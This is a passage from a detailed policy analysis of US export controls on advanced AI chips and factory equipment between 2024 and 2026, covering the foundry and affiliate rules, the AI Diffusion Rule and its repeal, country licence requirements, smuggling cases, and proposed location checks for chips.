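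Huang had asked for the rules, and BIS could have answered him under existing law by sending Nvidia a letter about the H20 in December 2023.

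## Shell companies, linked factories and reversed presumptions (2024 to 2026)

Huawei got around the controls by hiding who the customer was, whereas Nvidia had redesigned its chips openly. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die made by TSMC. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The order had come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing any business with Huawei.

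TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. In November 2024, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC by letter to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

Estimates of the number of dies differ. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that government sources had put it at more than two million. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters the next month that TSMC had made almost three million dies matching Sophgo's design, and that they had probably reached Huawei. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two such dies, so these estimates imply enough for 1 million to 1.5 million processors, before any losses in packaging.

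TSMC knew the manufacturing process, the die size and how many dies Sophgo was buying. It had also made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the 2020 rules, so its engineers might have noticed a resemblance. But it couldn't track the dies after delivery. An analyst argued that TSMC might still be responsible because the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei was too high, according to Tweakers' Dutch summary of Reuters' reporting.

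Since October 2023, BIS had advised factories to treat the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a sign that a chip probably needed a licence. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits in 3A090, either by themselves or once another company had packaged them. A factory could therefore follow the guidance and still make a controlled chip for a customer who lied.

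TSMC could be liable on two grounds. If it knew, in the EAR's broad sense, that the dies were for Huawei, it needed a licence under the 2020 rules. If the dies met the control thresholds in 3A090 when they left TSMC, sending them to China needed a licence regardless of the end user. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. The regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the unlawful sales, so a fine of that size would imply unlawful sales of at least $500 million. BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty since.

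### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS responded by changing what a factory has to assume. Under the foundry due diligence rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) put into effect on 16 January 2025 with compliance from 31 January, a factory works through the following steps before it ships a chip:

1. **Is it an advanced logic chip?** The rule covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors. If the chip is older technology, the factory can stop here.
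2. **Who designed it?** If the designer is "approved" or "authorised", the factory may accept that the chip is not a controlled AI chip.
3. **Who packaged it, and how many transistors does it have?** If the factory packaged the chip itself outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, or an approved packaging company did, that company may confirm that the count is below a set limit.
4. **If neither applies,** the factory must presume that the chip is covered by the strictest paragraph of 3A090 and meant for data centres, and needs a licence where that paragraph requires one.

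The same presumption applies to packaging and testing companies when they ship chips.

BIS initially named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Tesla and Boeing, and 24 approved packagers. A committee of several agencies decides which companies join the lists. It considers a company's ownership, compliance record and relationships with other companies, among other things. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country can't be approved.

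An authorised designer has not been through this vetting. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly friendly countries (Country Groups A:1 and A:5), and no ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country. It must also give the factory information about itself and its chips, which the factory reports to BIS every quarter. The factory fills in a questionnaire about each such customer, which covers whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. BIS originally planned that from 13 April 2026 a designer would have this status only if it had applied for approval, and only for 180 days from the application.

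The transistor limits rise over time for chips without HBM:

| Shipment completed in | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | Not stated |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS's explanation of the rule gives no separate figure for 2028. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to continue until 2029, but a cautious factory might apply the 30 billion limit instead.

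Nobody actually counts the transistors. For each die, the rule uses

approximate transistor count = transistors the process can fit per mm² × die area in mm²

and then adds up all the dies in the package. If a process can fit 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a package reaches 30 billion at 300 square millimetres of silicon. Two dies of 200 square millimetres each would pass the limit separately, but they come to 40 billion in one package and fail. This deals with the customer who splits a design and has someone else put it together.

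The formula also reverses an incentive in the October 2023 density test, which rewarded designers for using more silicon. Under the transistor test, extra silicon raises the count even if its circuits do nothing. The H20, with a die of 814 square millimetres, would be far over the limit. But Nvidia is an approved designer, so the presumption doesn't apply to its chips, and the foundry rule, which was aimed at customers who give false figures, did nothing to stop open redesigns.

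### Who has to prove what

With a threshold alone, the factory needs a licence only if the chip exceeds the limit, so the chip ships if a customer lies and the factory can't tell. If the rule instead presumes that the chip exceeds the limit, the factory can't ship it without a licence unless a credible outsider vouches for it. A shell company then gains nothing by hiding its design or its customer.

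Suppose a foundry has 1,000 orders for advanced chips from designers it doesn't know, and 20 of the orders are for disguised AI chips. If its engineers can spot half of the false descriptions, a threshold lets 10 of those orders through. Under the presumption, trusted packagers might confirm that 900 of the orders are for small chips. The other 100, of which 20 are disguised and 80 are genuine, need a licence. The presumption stops 10 more false orders than the threshold, but delays 80 genuine ones. These numbers are invented, but any presumption delays some genuine orders to stop false ones, and as false orders become rarer, it delays more genuine orders for each false one it stops.

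The foundry rule also relies on the manufacturing process and the transistor count, which a factory can check more easily than a chip's performance. A threshold on these measures would be too crude by itself, since many phone and laptop chips use the same processes, but it works as a first filter because designers have ways to show that a chip is harmless.

The weak point is that BIS trusts chip designers based on where they are headquartered. It assumed that designers in Taiwan and friendly countries were less likely to misstate what they had ordered. That may be true of most of them, but a buyer who can set up a front company in China can try to set one up in Taiwan with a nominal local owner. BIS may notice this from the questionnaire and quarterly reports, though probably after some chips have shipped.

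BIS expected the rule to bring 375 more licence applications a year. Large designers were mostly on the first list and had little to do. A small designer with a small chip could also manage if it used an approved packager or had the foundry package the chip, though this limited its choice of supplier. The burden was heaviest for a young company with a large chip, such as an AI start-up. It could apply for approval based on credible plans, but the agencies had drawn up the first list partly by considering whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips, which a start-up lacks.

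### A later deadline and fewer exits

Six days before the April 2026 application deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. BIS said designers needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process their applications. It expected the extension to produce 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

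A designer that applies on 31 December can count as authorised until late June 2027. If BIS hasn't decided by then, the designer loses that status because of a delay it doesn't control. A large company can cope with a few months without a factory more easily than a start-up with one product.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the presumption much harder to escape. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the agency wanted more oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists three ways Chinese companies could still get computing power: using foreign factories, renting computing power, and diverting chips through other countries.

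The new rule removed the transistor-count route for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China and the other countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It did the same for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These designers now generally have to be approved or authorised, and Chinese designers cannot get either status. A Chinese company that designs a phone processor with 15 billion transistors can no longer clear it by having TSMC confirm the count.

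The rule also requires a licence for any destination for chips covered by the strictest paragraph of 3A090 if their designer is neither approved nor authorised, as National Law Review explains. To apply worldwide, the foundry rule had originally relied on a separate licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it has been unclear since then which parts of the older framework still applied. The new requirement resolved that uncertainty for chip designers.

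The rule also hit companies in Israel, a close US partner. Israel is not in Country Group A:1 or A:5, so its chip designers can't be authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that those making advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Authorised status depends on where a company is headquartered, so an Israeli company with a perfect record fails a test that an unknown Taiwanese company can pass. BIS can fix this by approving companies individually, but they need licences while they wait.

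TSMC's response went beyond AI chips. It told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese designers could generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips did not use HBM or advanced packaging. Before the change, TSMC could check certain Chinese designs itself and make those that fell outside the controls. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had still had access to its 7-nanometre process, though Reuters could not verify how.

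TSMC's guidance also called for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. Checks like these might have raised questions about Sophgo's dies.

Some of the burden fell on companies that had nothing to do with China. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC also held shipments for non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance. A source told Nikkei that the rule affected chips for phones and self-driving cars, and would hit many start-ups in Asia. The presumption had covered all chips made with these processes since January 2025, and the November rule removed ways of rebutting it, though Tom's Hardware presents the change as extending the controls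 to all such chips.

### A bridge between two factories

The controls on chip factories had a similar problem with boundaries. Since 2022, a seller had needed a licence to supply equipment it knew was for a building in China where advanced chips were made. Factories for older chips were easier to supply. BIS applied the rule building by building, which gave sellers something definite to check.

In October 2024 SemiAnalysis described two neighbouring buildings in Shanghai owned by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. One made advanced chips and was under tight controls. The other was nominally for older chips, so it could buy American tools more freely. An enclosed bridge joined the buildings, and automated carriers could move wafers (the discs of silicon on which chips are made) between them.

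Making chips from a wafer takes hundreds of steps, and many of the machines that clean, coat or etch the wafer can be used for both old and new designs. SMIC could in principle put such a machine in the less controlled building, send advanced wafers over the bridge for one step and bring them back. The two buildings would work as a single advanced factory, even though the seller had truthfully named a building that made older chips in its paperwork. Whether anyone broke the law would depend on what the seller knew and what SMIC had told it.

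The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in December 2024 by warning sellers about orders for a factory physically connected to another that makes advanced chips. The warning was one of eight red flags BIS added in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A red flag obliges the seller to find out more but does not itself require a licence. If the answers don't resolve the doubt, the seller should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence. A seller that ignores a red flag will also find it much harder to say later that it didn't know.

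BIS could instead have defined connected buildings as one factory. That rule would have been simpler to apply, but it would have covered a genuine older factory that shared a corridor with an advanced one, and SMIC could have avoided it by removing the bridge. The red flag at least lets a company with a genuine older factory explain the connection. But it also depends on a physical connection, and wafers travel in sealed containers that can go by lorry instead. Road transport is slower and risks contamination, so removing the bridge would raise SMIC's costs but might not separate the two factories.

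The January 2025 foundry rule widened controls that BIS had just extended to foreign-made equipment going to 16 named organisations that supported advanced chipmaking in China. The controls now also covered equipment for any site where the seller knew that advanced chips were being made, so a chipmaker could no longer avoid them by running the site through a company that wasn't on the list.

### The 50 percent rule

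New companies are a problem for the whole Entity List. BIS had long treated a listed company's legally distinct subsidiary as a separate company, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025). A listed company could therefore register a new subsidiary within days and buy through it until BIS noticed. Each new listing needs evidence, agreement between agencies and a published rule, and BIS had needed three rounds of listings for Huawei's affiliates alone.

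The Affiliates Rule, which BIS released on 29 September 2025, replaced this chase with an ownership test. A foreign company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they hold at least 50 percent of it. The rule adds up the shares of different listed owners and follows ownership through chains of companies. BIS modeled the test on one that the Treasury Department has long used for financial sanctions.

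| Who owns the buyer (A and B are listed) | Does the rule cover the buyer? |
|---|---|
| A owns 50% | Yes |
| A owns 30% and B owns 20% | Yes, because the shares add up to 50% |
| A owns 50% of C, and C owns 50% of the buyer | Yes, although A's indirect stake is only 25% |
| A owns 49%, and A's managers own 51% personally | No, but A's stake is a red flag |
| A's unlisted parent owns 100% | No, but BIS advises caution |

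The last two rows show how a group might arrange its ownership to avoid the rule. A listed company can sell 2 percent of a subsidiary to a friendly investor and keep control through the board, a loan or a supply contract, much as British companies did with off-the-books subsidiaries in the 1980s. The rule also applies only down the ownership chain, so a listed company's unlisted parent can set up a sister company in which the listed one owns nothing.

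BIS anticipated some of this. The 50 percent ownership threshold settles the easy cases. Below it, a significant minority stake, a shared board member or another sign of control is a red flag that the seller must resolve before shipping. This is harder to exploit than a threshold alone, but the seller has to do the investigating and may see only what the buyer chooses to show it.

The lists contained more than 3,000 names, and the rule probably raised the number of restricted companies to tens of thousands, according to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025). The government's screening list does not name the additional companies, so sellers have to trace ownership themselves or pay someone to do it, which could be a lot of work. A seller that gets the ownership wrong can break the rule without knowing it. If a seller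 knows that a listed company owns part of the buyer but can't find out how much, it can apply for a licence and explain how it tried to find out.

The formula also would not have caught every shell company. Nobody has publicly shown that Huawei owned half of Sophgo, and without such a stake the Affiliates Rule would not have applied to Sophgo's orders. The rule would miss any front company that works for a fee or as a favour, because it has no ownership link to the company it serves.

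The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. Ten days after it came out, China announced new limits on rare earth exports. China agreed to suspend those limits in talks between President Trump and President Xi in South Korea, and BIS then suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). The rule's breadth made it effective against new subsidiaries, but it also affected so many Chinese companies that Beijing had good reason to bargain over it.

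The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return to 10 January 2027. Until then, as before the rule, the Entity List does not cover a legally distinct subsidiary of a listed company unless BIS names it.

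The suspension matters less for the most powerful AI chips, because the chip rules already cover subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. It reopens the gap for goods that an ordinary Chinese company can buy without a licence but a listed one cannot, such as less powerful chips and some factory equipment.

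## Diversion through third countries: quantity caps, country licences and location checks (2023 to 2026)

A seller can check a chip's score, its designer and its buyer's owners before shipping, but diversion happens afterwards. A company buys the chip in a country where the sale is legal, and someone then sends it on to China. This trade became more attractive as BIS closed the legal routes, because a buyer who can't get a redesigned chip will pay more for a smuggled one. The smuggled chip is also better, because a diverted H100 has the computing power that Nvidia removed to make the H20.

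BIS can answer a redesigned chip by changing the rule, but to stop diversion it has to find out where the chips went. The way companies sell chips makes this hard. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and others through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" of the diversion. The reseller is liable even if it is foreign, but BIS can rarely inspect a foreign reseller's records without help from that reseller's government.

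### How many chips

Customs offices don't count smuggled chips, so every total is an estimate from partial evidence. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The top of that range is at least 20 times the bottom, so the median is a weak basis for judging whether enforcement is improving.

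*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of $1 billion for the Nvidia chips that reportedly reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. The *Financial Times* published an estimate of that size in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. Assuming each chip cost between $30,000 and $60,000, $1 billion would buy about 17,000 to 33,000 chips. At that rate, the total for a year would be 67,000 to 133,000, which is within the range for 2024.

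### What prosecutors allege

In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals living in California with illegally exporting controlled Nvidia chips to China. They allege that the pair began in the month of the first chip rule, October 2022, and kept going until July 2025, using Malaysian and Singaporean freight companies as go-betweens.

On 1 October 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under paperwork that misstated the end users. The servers contained RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 gaming cards as well as A100s and H100s. If the allegation is true, Chinese buyers found gaming cards useful enough to smuggle, although BIS had treated them more leniently than data-centre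 chips.

A third indictment from 2026 accuses three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report an allegation that the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China.

In the two cases that Rajaraman and colleagues describe, investigators pieced together the alleged diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then, the new owners had long had access to the chips. Prosecution can still deter other sellers, but how much depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught.

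Two 2026 cases that did not involve AI chips show how large penalties from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can be. The bureau's *News and Updates* reports that Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-factory equipment, agreed in February to pay about $252 million for sending machines to South Korea for assembly and then on to a listed Chinese company without a licence. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. In June, the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for unlicensed sales to Huawei worth $72 million, after disclosing them itself.

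Suppose a dishonest company makes a profit of 20 percent on each diverted sale. If it expects to pay twice the value of the goods when caught, diversion stops being profitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds 10 percent. If it expects to pay half the value, the threshold is 40 percent. This calculation leaves out prison, which individuals may fear more than a fine. But a front company with no assets in the United States can ignore the fine and close.

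### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to address diversion worldwide with a single rule. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights (the numbers learned in training) of certain advanced AI models. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January, but companies generally did not have to comply until 15 May.

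The rule required a licence to send the most tightly controlled chips to any country in the world. It then divided countries into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The United States' 18 closest partners | Japan, the United Kingdom, Taiwan | An exception let companies based there buy without a licence |
| Most other countries | Singapore, Poland, Brazil | BIS would normally approve licences up to a national cap |
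| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia | Presumption of denial |

For most countries in the middle group, the cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met security conditions could get more. An approved company from the middle group could build computing power equal to up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. An approved cloud company from the United States or a close partner could put up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

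License Exception Low Processing Performance exempted small orders. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, about 1,700 H100s, and these did not count towards the national cap. A university or a hospital would therefore not have to wait for a licence.

### From redesigning chips to splitting orders

A limit on each chip gives makers a reason to lower a chip's score. A cap on total TPP removes most of that incentive, because a buyer who chooses chips with half the computing power can buy twice as many but gets the same total. The only remaining incentive is to redesign a chip so that it falls outside the strictest paragraph of 3A090, as the H20 did, because such a chip would not have counted towards the cap.

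But an annual allowance for each customer rewards a buyer for looking like several customers. Suppose someone wants 17,000 H100s in a middle-group country, for a total of 268.6 million TPP:

| Plan | TPP per customer per year | Licence? |
|---|---|---|
| One company buys 17,000 H100s | 268.6 million | Yes |
| One company buys 34,000 chips with half the TPP | 268.6 million | Yes |
| Ten companies buy 1,700 H100s each | 26.86 million | No |
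| Five companies buy 1,700 H100s each in December and again in January | 26.86 million | No |

The first plan would also use 34 percent of the country's cap for three years, while the last two would use none of it. Registering ten companies costs very little compared with buying 17,000 H100s, which would cost about $500 million at $30,000 each.

Splitting an order among ten companies can be avoidance or evasion. It is evasion if one person secretly controls all ten and lies to the sellers about who will use the chips. If ten independent businesses each buy 1,700 chips and rent them to the same customer, each order may be lawful. A seller who sees only one order would struggle to tell the difference.

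A cap is also harder to check than a threshold, because working out how much of it is left requires knowing what every exporter has shipped. BIS would therefore have to keep a running count for each country and customer.

### Objections, and eighteen months without enforcement

Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would harm American competitiveness. Critics also argued that countries facing a cap would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected that the rule divided the European Union, with 10 member states among the closest partners and 17 in the middle group. Poland, for example, faced a cap while Germany, in the same single market, could import freely.

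Supporters of the rule wanted the largest AI data centres to stay in the United States and allied countries. A government could raise its country's cap by agreeing to security commitments, which gave it a reason to police its own companies. The rule also made it pointless for smugglers to move from one middle-group country to another, because the same restrictions applied there. Anthropic, an AI developer with Chinese competitors, supported the rule but asked BIS to lower the 1,700-chip allowance because it worried about smuggling.

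On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. BIS said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. But BIS left the text in the regulations, and in June 2026 the eCFR still showed a licence requirement for "any destination worldwide".

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) explains that, in practice, BIS enforced the licence requirement only for some destinations and buyers. It enforced the requirement for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the United States treats as higher risk, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of friendlier countries. It also enforced it for buyers headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyers were located. The regulations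 therefore required a licence to ship H100s to a Brazilian company in Brazil, but BIS's guidance did not.

BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review, the repeal removed the country groups, the control on model weights, the exception for small orders and a programme for approved data centres. BIS kept the general programme for approved buyers and an exception for companies that manufacture advanced computing products.

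### Licences for five countries

The November 2026 rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule replaced its worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips with one that covers exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries have a higher than normal risk of diversion. It reviews applications case by case and considers how well the country's own export controls work and how closely its government cooperates on enforcement.

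The licence requirement doesn't apply to recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Their suppliers must instead send BIS a monthly report, which provides useful data but only after the chips have shipped. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the report gives the product, quantity, TPP and date of each shipment, and identifies the parties and their parent companies.

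The exclusion gives American cloud companies a large advantage. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects new projects by companies with Chinese links to be delayed by months. Telecoms companies, research institutes and governments that want their own chips will also need licences, but firms that rent from an American cloud provider will be less affected. Hendrichs adds that lenders won't finance a data centre until they know when its chips will arrive.

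These burdens fall mostly on honest buyers, though BIS had some reason to choose Southeast Asia. Hendrichs says most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the previous two years went through the region. The prosecutions of August 2025 and October 2026 both involve alleged routes through Singapore and Malaysia.

But the defendants in those two cases lived or did business in California, and the third case involves people affiliated with an American company. An American headquarters is therefore weak evidence that a company will keep its chips out of China. The exclusion is easier to defend on enforcement grounds, since US investigators can search an American company's offices and prosecutors can take it to court.

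In the National Law Review's summary, the exclusion applies if the "ultimate consignee or end user" is American. If this means only one of them has to be American, a US company could receive chips for a foreign user without a licence. The monthly report would name that user, but BIS would read it after delivery.

### Is the United Arab Emirates covered?

Law firms differ on how the licence rules treat the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Holland & Knight lists it alongside the five countries as a destination with a new licence requirement. The National Law Review names only the five, and Greenberg Traurig says the UAE is treated separately.

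The July 2026 rule on the UAE resolves most of the disagreement. Sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips there, but the requirement is older than the November rule and has different exceptions. In July, BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to the more favourable A:5. The move would normally have ended enforcement of the chip licence requirement, so BIS wrote that it would keep enforcing it for the UAE. When the November rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, BIS needed a separate one to keep the restriction on the UAE, which is probably why Holland & Knight calls the requirement new.

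A shipment to the UAE needs no licence if the ultimate consignee and all the end users are on an approved list. The list includes:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- two Emirati AI companies, which must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again;
- certain US-headquartered AI companies and their subsidiaries.

This is stricter than the exclusion for the five countries, which covers any US-headquartered recipient as long as its supplier files the reports. An American company that isn't on the list can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence but needs one for the same chips in the UAE. However, the July rule allows sales to listed buyers without monthly reports, although those sales are still subject to the controls on forbidden users and uses.

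### Where the trade might move next

A list of countries has the same weakness as a list of companies: smugglers can switch to a country that isn't on it. Someone who can no longer order chips through Malaysia could try a country outside the five and the higher-risk groups, such as the Philippines. The Diffusion Rule would have treated Malaysia and the Philippines alike. The new rule affects far fewer honest buyers, but it depends on BIS noticing new routes quickly.

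BIS can respond without designing a new system. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the existing one after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026). Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US control system. That risk might lead a government to tighten its checks, but one whose neighbour has just been restricted might also try to attract that neighbour's lawful data-centre business.

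The review policies are also uneven. According to Steptoe, BIS generally presumes approval for applications to export to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, except arms-embargoed countries, but applies no presumption to applications for Singapore. On paper, a sale to a country in one of these older risk groups may therefore be easier to license than a sale to Singapore, though how BIS handles actual applications may matter more.

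People diverting chips could also use American-owned buyers in the same countries, or start by buying chips inside the United States, which doesn't need an export licence. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad instead of importing them, though the November rule restricts this above 12 million TPP at a data centre or a linked group of data centres.

### Checking chips after the sale

A country licence tells BIS where a chip is supposed to go. Someone still has to check that it went there and stayed. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that they think BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year:

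| Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | High | Established | Invasive |
| Video inspections with fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
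| Random requests to return a chip | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |
| Location checks by signal delay | High | Novel | Not invasive |
| Stronger checks on customers' identities | Medium | Established | Not invasive |
| Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Comparing a buyer's stated use with its business | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
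| Audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply | Medium | Novel | Relatively invasive |

"High" means a method is difficult to evade even for a well-funded group linked to a government. "Low" means a moderately resourced opponent could defeat it alone. The ratings are the authors' judgements, not test results, and some look generous. The authors rate inspections as highly effective but also discuss the Super Micro indictment. Inspectors can make the kind of deception alleged there harder by switching on the equipment and having the chips identify themselves cryptographically.

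Inspectors also need to know which chips they should find. BIS's export records show how many chips a company has received over time but not how many it has now. Approved data centres under the Diffusion Rule had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty to other companies. The repeal of November 2026 ended the programme that required these logs and reports.

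A central registry of serial numbers and owners would fill this gap. BIS could then pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, a deadline too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China unnoticed. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45 percent a year in one group of 1,056), so removing a few more would not disrupt them much.

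Such a check works well against large diversions. If a company has diverted a share *f* of its chips and BIS asks for *n* of them at random, the chance that at least one is missing is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a company has diverted 10 percent of its chips and BIS asks for 30 chips, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one is missing. If the company has diverted 1 percent, the chance falls to 26 percent, and BIS would need to ask for about 300 chips to raise it to 95 percent. A registry would also have to cover resales abroad, and some foreign governments might not cooperate.

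BIS doesn't have the staff to do most of this itself. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that wouldn't be enough. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors. The January 2026 rule on the H200 already relies on independent laboratories to test chips before they go to China, but no accreditation system exists for auditors who check chips after a sale. BIS would also have to make sure that auditors were willing to report the chip owners who paid them.

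Inspections of known sites can miss unknown ones. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early inspections focused on particular facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, an inspector who finds every declared chip in Singapore learns nothing about chips that a smuggler bought through another company.

### Distance from delay

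Location checks by signal delay use the fact that no message can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds, so another device nearby can't answer for it. The server measures the time until the reply arrives.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so

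maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × (round-trip time − processing time, in milliseconds)

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip 8 milliseconds after contacting it. If the signal travelled by fibre, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away. Even a radio signal travelling at the speed of light could have covered only 1,200 kilometres each way. Both limits ignore processing time, which would put the chip closer. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there by fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip isn't in Hong Kong.

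A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, or it could be in Singapore on a congested network. A single slow reply therefore justifies another check. Repeated slow replies from a site that used to reply quickly would be more suspicious.

BIS would have to decide how slow a reply it would accept. Accepting only the fastest replies would lead it to accuse many honest owners, but allowing for network delays would let an opponent with an unusually fast connection hide extra distance. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond hides about 100 kilometres. In their simulation of an ordinary 5G mobile connection, a limit that accepts 99.9 percent of honest replies was 39.28 milliseconds above the fastest honest reply. That margin could hide more than 3,900 kilometres, enough to make a chip in Hong Kong look as if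 it might be in Singapore.

Their own design reduces the gap to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres, by putting a radio inside the chip package and using a faster type of 5G service. They have simulated the design but not built it, and each data centre would need a private mobile cell run by a licensed carrier. The design would not help with chips already in use.

The simpler, internet-based version is closer to deployment. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have made a basic prototype for the H100 and that Nvidia is building location checks, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. They estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The method works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it can't find chips that disappear from a warehouse or in transit. An opponent could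 also interfere with the connection or take over one of the trusted servers. These weaknesses make the "high" rating optimistic unless BIS has many servers and a registry that lists where each chip should be.

### Privacy, security and the Chip Security Act

The delay measurement reveals little about a chip's owner. It shows roughly where the chip is and that it is running, but not what it is calculating. A registry is more sensitive because it would show who owns the world's most advanced AI chips and where they are, which would be useful to a spy or a saboteur.

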